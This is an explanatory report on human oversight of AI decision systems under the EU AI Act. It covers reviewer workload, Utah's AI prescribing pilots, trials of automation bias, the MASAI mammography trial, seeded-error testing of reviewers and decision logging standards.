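The draft lists four intervention functions, which also appear in Article 14. Reviewers can disregard an output and proceed as if the system had not produced it, as when a radiologist ignores a flag. They can override it with another decision, as when a loan officer approves an applicant whom the model rejected. They can reverse something that has already taken effect, such as a cut in benefits. They can also move the system to a safe state, for example by stopping a shuttle at the roadside.

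The functions a reviewer needs depend on the kind of review. A benefits officer who checks last week's decisions can no longer disregard them, so the software must let the officer reverse them, and the authority must be able to find and repay the people affected. Someone watching an automated shuttle first needs a way to put it into a safe state, because there is no time to work out a better route.

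The reviewer also needs authority to use these functions. If an override requires a manager's signature, or staff follow an informal rule to "check with the vendor first", the wait counts towards the time to act. Reviewers also have less reason to override the system if their employer counts overrides against their productivity.

### Workload, competence and independence

A reviewer who receives 400 cases in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, assuming no breaks. If 20 of the cases need ten minutes each, the other 380 get 44 seconds each. An hour of breaks reduces that to 35 seconds.

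It is safer to base the number of reviewers on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes three minutes and a reviewer works seven hours a day, excluding breaks, one person can check 140 cases a day, so 400 cases a day require three people. A deployer that can't afford three people should have its reviewers properly check the riskiest cases, plus a random sample of the rest to find errors there.

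Alerts need spare capacity because they arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and the time to handle them varies widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a single operator starts on a new one:

average wait = average handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the share of working time spent on alerts. If each alert takes three minutes, the average wait is 12 minutes at 80% load and 57 minutes at 95%. The operator with the overheating batch has 30 minutes and needs 10, which leaves 20 minutes for waiting. That is usually enough at 80% load but usually not at 95%. The draft standard has a clause on "overload and conflict", but the clause's heading doesn't give a permitted load.

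Heavy workloads can also lead reviewers to have a machine do their checking. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune attributes the AI use to the volume of work but gives no workload figures. When reviewers use AI this way, the check is recorded as human even though no human did it.

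A second reviewer helps only to the extent that they catch errors the first one misses. If each catches 80% of errors and their failures are independent, together they miss 4%. If the second sees that the first approved the case and simply agrees, together they miss 20%, with twice the staff. The AI Act requires two reviewers for remote biometric identification. For this use, the draft has a clause on keeping the reviewers independent and another on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches.

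Reviewers need to understand the AI system as well as their own field. A medical licence shows that a doctor can treat acne, but not that the doctor knows which photographs a particular program is likely to get wrong. VDE expected the standard to cover the instructions for use, including the skills that a provider should specify for the deployer's reviewers. Reviewers also need enough information on screen to find an error. A doctor can judge very little from the name of the proposed cream alone, and needs to see the photographs, the patient's answers about pregnancy and other medicines, and a warning if the system wasn't validated for that kind of case.

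### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

Utah is testing whether physicians can safely check an AI system less as its record grows. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software diagnoses mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribes skin treatments. Patients upload photos of their faces and provide health information. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software can choose only from preapproved treatments.

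Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules only for the activities in the company's proposal. It bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service. It can't waive federal law, and law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review.

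Press reports and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages differently:

| Stage | Press reports | The state's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The software prescribes and a physician reviews its decisions daily, for 500 patients | Weekly review afterwards, once physicians and software agree in at least 95% of cases with no missed hard stops |
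| 3 | A physician checks a sample each week | Monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the second stage ends with the 500th patient, which would make it 400 patients long. The binding version is Schedule B of the agreement, which contains the company's safety protocol.

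The press version differs substantially from the state's. In the press version, the pilot moves on after a set number of patients, whereas the state's version requires a good enough result "across hundreds of cases", which 100 patients could hardly provide.

How much each stage can reveal depends mainly on how many prescriptions physicians check. The table below assumes that each patient gets one prescription and that physicians recognise every serious error. For the third stage, it uses an invented volume of 1,000 prescriptions a month, of which physicians check 10%.

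| Stage | Prescriptions checked | Highest error rate still plausible if they find none | Chance of finding at least one if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 39% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.6% | 92% |
| 3 | 100 a month | 3% on one month's sample | 39% in a month |

The first stage can therefore reveal a common fault, but it would probably miss a serious error that affects one patient in 200. If physicians catch only 70% of serious errors, the true rate could be about 4% even when they find none in the first stage. Seeded errors, which the next section covers, would show what share physicians catch.

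#### Evidence for ending prior approval

The 95% threshold measures agreement, which is a poor substitute for correctness. Two competent doctors may choose different creams without either making a mistake, while a doctor who sees the software's answer first may approve it even if it is wrong. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, so by its own account it had already passed the threshold before the pilot began. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. At 96% agreement, 10,000 cases would include 400 disagreements, and a missed pregnancy would be far more serious than a different choice of cream.

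The state could have two physicians prescribe separately, without seeing the software's answer. This would show how often doctors disagree with one another, and the state could judge the software's 95% against that rate. The two physicians could then classify each disagreement by the harm it might have caused.

The other condition concerns hard stops, the rules that block the software from prescribing to minors, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, people with severe acne and others at higher risk. The total number of cases overstates how thoroughly these rules are tested. If 5% of patients should trigger a hard stop, only 15 of 300 cases test the rules. Even if the software passes all 15, its miss rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. Before treating anyone, the company could test the rules on several hundred artificial patient records, an inexpensive way to get a much more precise estimate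 of the miss rate.

#### Evidence for moving to samples

Once the software prescribes alone, the hard stops have to prevent harm in real time, because the physician can only limit it afterwards. A week's delay is probably tolerable when a cream does not work, but a patient who should never have received the medicine could use it for up to a week, or a month under a monthly audit. The case for the second stage therefore depends on how rarely the software prescribes to patients who should not receive the medicine.

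In the third stage, with the invented volume and an error rate of 0.5%, physicians would need to check about 600 prescriptions for a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error. That would take six months, during which about 30 patients would receive a wrong prescription. Weekly check-ins may reveal some of these errors sooner, because Nolla refers patients who are not improving to its clinicians. The state also requires the company to report severe adverse events within 24 hours and return to full physician review. Neither measure will identify patients who feel fine and don't know that their prescription was wrong.

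Every prescription is still issued under a named physician's licence, but with a 10% audit, that physician may never see nine out of ten of them. By Sterz and colleagues' account, the physician lacks the causal power and knowledge that responsibility requires, at least when the software prescribes. The price also creates pressure to keep review short, since patients pay $4.99 a month, which buys about two minutes of a doctor's time at an assumed $150 an hour.

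#### Results from the earlier refill pilot

The Nolla pilot has no published results yet. The closest evidence comes from Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions in Utah. The company could originally stop having physicians review every renewal after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later required 250 in each group of medicines. With ten equal groups, for example, the old rule would have meant 25 checks per group. If reviewers found no errors in 25 checks, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%, compared with 1.2% after 250. Once full review ends, reviewers sample about 10% of renewals, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

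About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of its disagreements with clinicians above "minor-to-moderate" medical risk. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the software found potential weaknesses. But a physician or other licensed practitioner was still authorising every prescription renewal, so these results provide little evidence of how safe the software would be alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit.

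In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has a working group that comments on proposals before approval, and the office's director told KSL that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

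### Grade

Choosing the kind of review by comparing response times is unproven in every field. An inspector could repeat a timed drill, but the European procedure is still a draft, and no measurements from working deployments show that the method reduces harm. Limits on workload and guarantees of authority are also unproven, since neither has an agreed pass mark.

Reducing human review in stages is a partly established practice for AI prescribing, though this judgment is provisional. Utah has numerical thresholds, and outside auditors can recalculate agreement rates from the decision logs. Utah has not yet shown that a system that passes the thresholds remains safe once physicians check only a sample of its decisions. In other fields, the practice is unproven.

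## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Reviewers with enough time and authority can still approve a wrong output or change a correct one. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and the false overrule rate is the share of correct outputs that they change. Review reduces errors only when reviewers fix more errors than they introduce.

### Review as signal detection

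Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a signal from noise. For a reviewer, the signal is a wrong output. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer overrules an output when suspicion passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false overrule rate. To raise only the catch rate, reviewers have to get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance in terms of this ability. People over-rely on AI when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice.

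Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly change 3% of the 9,800 correct ones:

errors after review = wrong outputs × (1 − catch rate) + correct outputs × false overrule rate

errors after review = 200 × 0.4 + 9,800 × 0.03 = 80 + 294 = 374

The reviewers caught most of the errors, yet the total rose from 200 to 374. Review breaks even when the new errors equal the 120 that reviewers caught:

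break-even false overrule rate = catch rate × wrong outputs ÷ correct outputs = 0.6 × 200 ÷ 9,800 ≈ 1.2%

The limit depends heavily on how good the system is. With the same 60% catch rate:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Break-even false overrule rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 25.7% |

An improvement to the system can therefore make review harmful. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct outputs. When the system is wrong 2% of the time, they remove more errors than they add. If an update halves the system's error rate to 1%, the limit on wrong changes falls to 0.6%, and the same reviewers add more errors than they remove.

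This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a wrongly changed output, the limit on the false overrule rate in the example rises from 1.2% to 6.1%, so a rate of 3% becomes acceptable. A deployer should choose this weighting before the test, as it would for net benefit in validation.

Telling the reviewers to overrule less often would help only a little. In the usual version of the theory, suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for wrong outputs and one for correct ones. The distance between their peaks, called d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart:

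d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false overrule rate) = 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With a d′ of 2.13, the best possible threshold gives a catch rate of about 22% and a false overrule rate of 0.2%, which leaves 174 errors, only 26 fewer than with no review. Larger gains require reviewers who have better information or know more.

Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil. To check this, experts need to establish ground truth only for the outputs that reviewers changed. In the example, reviewers changed 414 outputs, and 120 of these changes (29%) were corrections. This check does not reveal the 80 errors that reviewers missed, so a deployer also needs seeded errors to measure the catch rate.

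### How reviewed systems compare with AI alone

Breaking even means the person and the system together do as well as the system alone. Many studies instead compare people with and without AI help, which shows whether AI helps people but not whether they catch its errors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, in standard deviations) but did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was stronger (g = 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the reviewer of a loan or a scan does.

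Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. On the birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. A deployer should therefore find out how well its reviewers perform on its own cases without the system.

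The pattern has persisted with generative models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular hospital or bank will do.

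### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The most direct test is to give professionals wrong advice on purpose. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mean diagnostic score of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

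Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the other cases were unaffected. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the next steps, so it measures harm to reasoning rather than how often physicians caught the errors.

An earlier experiment, by Dratsch and others, tested whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced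 radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Both experiments used far higher error rates than most deployers would accept, 30% in the mammogram readings and 50% in the altered set of ChatGPT cases. Frequent errors might make reviewers more alert, in which case they would catch an even smaller share of errors in ordinary work. But reviewers may also take more care with real patients than with written cases.

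There is less evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which the researchers checked whether doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. They tried to tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

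### What explanations, training and delay changed

Explanations are meant to let the reviewer check the system's reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they did not help participants catch errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations did make them less likely to override correct advice, which they did 25.4% of the time with an explanation and 30.1% without one. At the rates measured with explanations, review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 40% of the time.

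The format of the AI's output also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in the output.

| Output shown | Model's accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
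|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, but with it radiologists still followed wrong diagnoses about as often as they did with almost no explanation. Part of the gain probably came from the model being right more often when it reasoned in steps. The list of five diagnoses did worst, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged radiologists from considering others. The figures for wrong diagnoses are based on only four to seven cases per format. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

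Citations can mislead reviewers in a similar way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Among physicians who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong AI answer, 92% kept their answer when they judged that no citation supported the AI, but only 35% kept it when they thought a citation did.

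Those two percentages come from 25 and 23 decisions. The researchers did not randomise the citations, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The software alone was right on about 87% of the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues combined three physicians' ratings. That set differs from the full set, but the comparison suggests that accepting every answer might have produced fewer errors than reviewing them.

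The meta-analyses give different results on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on the combined performance of people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but they call that analysis exploratory. Neither result shows that explanations help reviewers catch more of the system's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not fix this.

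In the Pakistani trial, flawed AI advice lowered physicians' scores even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. The trial had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so how much the training helped is unknown.

Warning reviewers about a particular case has better support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues together, the effect of the light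 can't be separated from that of the accuracy figure. The light could also make matters worse if the three models share ChatGPT's mistake and it shows green.

Forcing people to wait before they see the advice gives them time to form their own view. *To Trust or to Think?* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs that made people think first, including a 30-second wait. The participants were online volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. This is weak evidence for imposing a delay on radiologists, who may also have urgent scans to read.

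A related idea is to ask doctors for their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and others that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis relative to conventional resources, but neither clearly outperformed AI alone.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Most of the medical experiments have a correct diagnosis that reviewers should reach. In hiring and lending, reviewers must also notice unfairness, and they may share the system's preferences. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

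The researchers first had 528 people do sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained models to predict their performance. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and the chosen applicants' real performance affected the professionals' pay. One group had no AI. A second used a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third used a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

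The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the bias over nationality.

Even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, participants often chose the other, and they would have earned more by following either model throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion (reluctance to follow a machine's advice) rather than automation bias (following it too readily). Participants overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences. An employer that counts overrides could mistake these participants for vigilant reviewers, although their overrides did not prevent discrimination.

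In later interviews and workshops with 13 people, participants said they put the company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. This supports including fitting intentions among Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design unit, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

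### Breast cancer screening in the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

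The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include cancers that screening missed and cancers that developed afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, met that test. The interval also includes no change, so the widely reported 12% reduction could be due to chance.

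Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists therefore found a larger share of cancers without recalling more healthy women. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

MASAI tested the software and radiologists together. It had no group in which the software decided alone, and the final results do not include the share of the software's errors that radiologists caught, so they can't show how much of the success came from radiologists correcting the software. It may have helped that a radiologist read every mammogram and that the software directed the second reading to the women at highest risk. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the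 work, though again only in an exploratory analysis.

### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the public policy researcher Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He argues that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed algorithms look safe without making them safe, which eases their adoption. In his view, the policies also let agencies avoid accountability.

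Suppose a benefits authority buys software that often cuts payments by mistake. The authority satisfies critics by requiring an official to approve each cut, and starts using the software. If the official catches few errors, claimants lose almost as much money as they would without the review, but the authority can now blame the official. Without the approval rule, the authority might have had to show that the software was accurate enough to use.

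The trials with wrong advice and the hiring study support Green's premise, but MASAI suggests it does not hold everywhere. Performance can also vary greatly within one group of reviewers, as it did when Chanda's physicians judged that a citation supported the AI. The evidence justifies the narrower conclusion that an organisation should not count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has measured what that reviewer catches.

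Financial regulators have similar doubts, for more practical reasons. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think retaining overall accountability is more important than having a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the AI does. The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden raised the problem of agents in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers in June. Computer Weekly quotes her as saying that a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

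A consortium that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, has debated the same question. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record one member's view that errors may become hard to detect as AI spreads, and that firms may therefore need to monitor a system's components in real time. The Bank reports that in June members suggested using exercises that simulate failures more often. These are the members' views, not the Bank's policy.

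Others would redesign oversight rather than abandon it. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. They argue that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the reviewers are and how well their interventions work, and that an organisation can improve all three. Gaudeul and colleagues propose that organisations check reviewers' overrides for bias, tell reviewers whether past decisions turned out well, and encourage them to base overrides on factors that only a person can judge. They based these proposals on interviews and workshops and did not test them.

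Green's own remedy is closer to these proposals than his criticism suggests. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and to give evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The agency's case would then go to democratic review. Both approaches therefore need a way to measure whether a particular group of reviewers catches errors.

### How to run a seeded-error test

Airports have long tested baggage officers this way. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The officer should mark it as a threat, and the screen then shows that it was artificial. This measures whether officers notice rare dangers during ordinary work. To test for automation bias, which the draft European standard prEN 18229-3 also covers, the deployer must show reviewers a wrong AI output as well as the difficult case.

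Realistic seeded errors come from the system's own mistakes. A hospital could take old scans in which the haemorrhage tool missed a bleed that doctors later confirmed, replace the patients' details, and show reviewers each scan with the tool's original "no bleed" result. If the test set contains only obvious bleeds, the measured catch rate will be too high. The set should include each type of error that matters, with enough of the most harmful ones to measure their catch rates separately. Experts who do not take the test should confirm that a competent reviewer could detect each error from the information on screen.

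People miss rare things more often, so the frequency of seeded errors affects the result. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a deployer handles 10,000 outputs a month with 200 real errors, adding 20 seeded errors raises the share of wrong outputs only from 2.0% to 2.2%, but collecting 100 results takes five months. Adding all 100 in one week would more than double that week's error rate and might make reviewers unusually alert.

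Reviewers should know that they are being tested, but not which outputs are seeds or when they will appear. Seeds need ordinary dates, file names and formatting. The person who inserts them should not review cases or share a workload with those who do, and the deployer should use each seed only once per team because colleagues discuss cases. Reporting results for the team rather than for individuals also helps, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 seeds could have a true catch rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may start overruling everything that looks odd, so the deployer must track the false overrule rate during the same period.

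The deployer should plan how to remove seeds safely before inserting any. Each seed carries a hidden tag that blocks real consequences, such as a letter, a payment or a call to the operating theatre. Once the reviewer has decided, the software reveals the seed and removes it. It also removes seeds that nobody has opened within a set time. At the end of each shift, someone checks that the number removed equals the number inserted, and stops the test if the numbers differ. Seeds must stay out of patient records, performance statistics and training data. The deployer should never create a seed by changing the output for a real patient or claimant. Where even a short distraction could cause harm, as with an automated shuttle in traffic, the test should run in a simulator.

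If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 50% to 70%. In the example with 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, the break-even false overrule rate is then between 1.0% and 1.4%. If the 100 seeds are split evenly among four types of error and reviewers catch 15 of the 25 seeds of one type, the interval for that type is about 41% to 77%. Narrowing the overall interval to plus or minus five percentage points takes about 370 seeds. These calculations assume that the results are independent, which is doubtful if two reviewers handle most of the seeds.

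The false overrule rate has to be measured on a separate sample. If reviewers wrongly change 12 of 1,000 correct outputs, the confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%, which is too wide to show whether the true rate is below a limit of 1.2%. Checking every output that reviewers change over several months usually takes less work, if the aim is to find out whether they do more good than harm.

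### Grade

AI-supported mammogram reading, as tested in the MASAI trial, is graded as established because the trial set a numerical limit in advance, took place within Sweden's screening programme and measured an outcome that an inspector could recalculate from patient records. The grade applies only to the arrangement as a whole, because it is still unknown how often the radiologists catch the software's errors.

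In other areas of medicine, and in hiring and lending, it is unproven that approval by a human reviewer reduces AI errors. The evidence comes mainly from experiments, and much of it is unfavourable. It is also unproven that explanations, training or forced delay help reviewers catch a larger share of errors. The traffic-light warning did well in one randomised trial, but there are no results from working hospitals.

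Planting known errors in AI outputs to test whether reviewers catch them is unproven in every field. An inspector could repeat such a test, but there is no agreed pass mark. Experience in baggage screening shows that the method is practical, but not that it reduces harm when people review AI outputs.

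## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Tests of reviewers show how people perform across many cases, but when an applicant complains about a refusal, the deployer also has to find out what happened in that case. Ordinary software logs may not be enough, because engineers keep them mainly to find faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these logs from audit records, which an outsider must be able to use long afterwards, perhaps with only partial access to the system.

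### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €12,000 loan in March. A credit-scoring model recommends refusal, a loan officer agrees, and she complains in June. The table shows a complete record of the decision, with invented entries, and what the bank could not find out if it lost each one.

| Item | Entry | Question the bank can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Income €2,600 a month; debt payments €900 a month, from that morning's credit report | Did the model have the right facts? |
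| System and model version | Credit model 4.2 | Which model should the bank rerun with corrected facts? |
| Settings | Recommend refusal if the predicted risk of default is above 8% | Why did this score lead to a refusal? |
| Output | 11% risk, "refuse" | Did the refusal start with the model or with the officer? |
| What the reviewer saw | The score, the recommendation and the total debt, but no list of debts | Could the officer have noticed a mistake? |
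| Time taken | Opened at 10:14:05, decided at 10:14:46 | Was there time for a proper check? |
| Action and reason | Officer 27 refused: "existing debts too high" | Did the officer rely on the debts or on something else? |
| Later outcome | Complaint in June; the bank finds an error and grants the loan | Was the refusal a mistake? |

With the whole record, the bank can trace the error. The applicant's credit report included €400 a month in debts that belonged to someone with the same name. When the bank reruns version 4.2 with the correct debts, the predicted risk falls to 6%, below the limit. The officer saw only the total of her debts and spent 41 seconds on the case. Retraining the model would not have helped, so the bank should instead fix how it matches credit reports to applicants and show officers the individual debts.

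Some of these items are harder to record than others. The bank can preserve what the reviewer saw by storing a screenshot, or the version of the screen layout and the data it displayed. The time taken is only an upper limit on how long the officer spent on the check. A check that took forty-one seconds was probably hurried, but one that took ten minutes may have included a phone call. A refused loan can't be repaid or defaulted on, so the bank has to rely on complaints, appeals and corrected data for the outcome. A generative model may answer the same input differently each time, so the bank must store the original output.

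*Brain API* (2026) proposes software that checks agents' plans against an organisation's policies, and describes a small test of how much a fuller record helps. The test used six questions that an auditor might ask, such as whether the system admitted a request and whether someone can re-derive the decision. The proposed record answered all six on average, while an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests answered two. The full score is unsurprising, since the questions and the record come from the same paper. The gaps in the ordinary log are more informative. It did not show which alternatives the system had considered.

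Formats for recording automated decisions often seem to be incomplete. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) examined more than 25 and found none that combined a decision's context and logic with human overrides, timing, links between systems and quality indicators. The bank's record may be spread over the provider's log, the bank's case file and a complaints database, which then need a shared case number to connect them.

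### The two logging standards

Two draft standards cover the automatic logs that Article 12 of the AI Act requires. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft written to support the Act. For technical requirements, it refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI systems in general. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division as deliberate, with the international standard providing the technical specification and the European one connecting it to the law.

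| | prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970 |
|---|---|---|
| What the logs should show | That the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose | Connections between events, where risk requires this and it is technically feasible |
| Human review | A heading on the people involved in review, under remote biometric identification | Human oversight as a trigger for logging, and overrides as an example of an event |
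| Retention | For irreversible harm, until someone can identify and attribute it | Retention policies in the technical documentation |
| Stage | Enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 | Final draft |

The first row matters most for the refused applicant. A log could satisfy the European draft's definition of traceability by showing that model 4.2 was the approved version and was scoring loans as intended, even if it didn't show that the officer spent 41 seconds on the case and never saw the list of debts. A bank that wants to reconstruct individual decisions will probably need to record more than the provider's system captures automatically.

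The international draft reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) states that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that logging costs money and can slow the system down. It therefore requires the technical documentation to justify the choice of events and to specify how to handle failures such as a full log memory. Otherwise, a tool that overwrites its oldest entries without warning could destroy evidence while the hospital believes it is keeping everything for two years.

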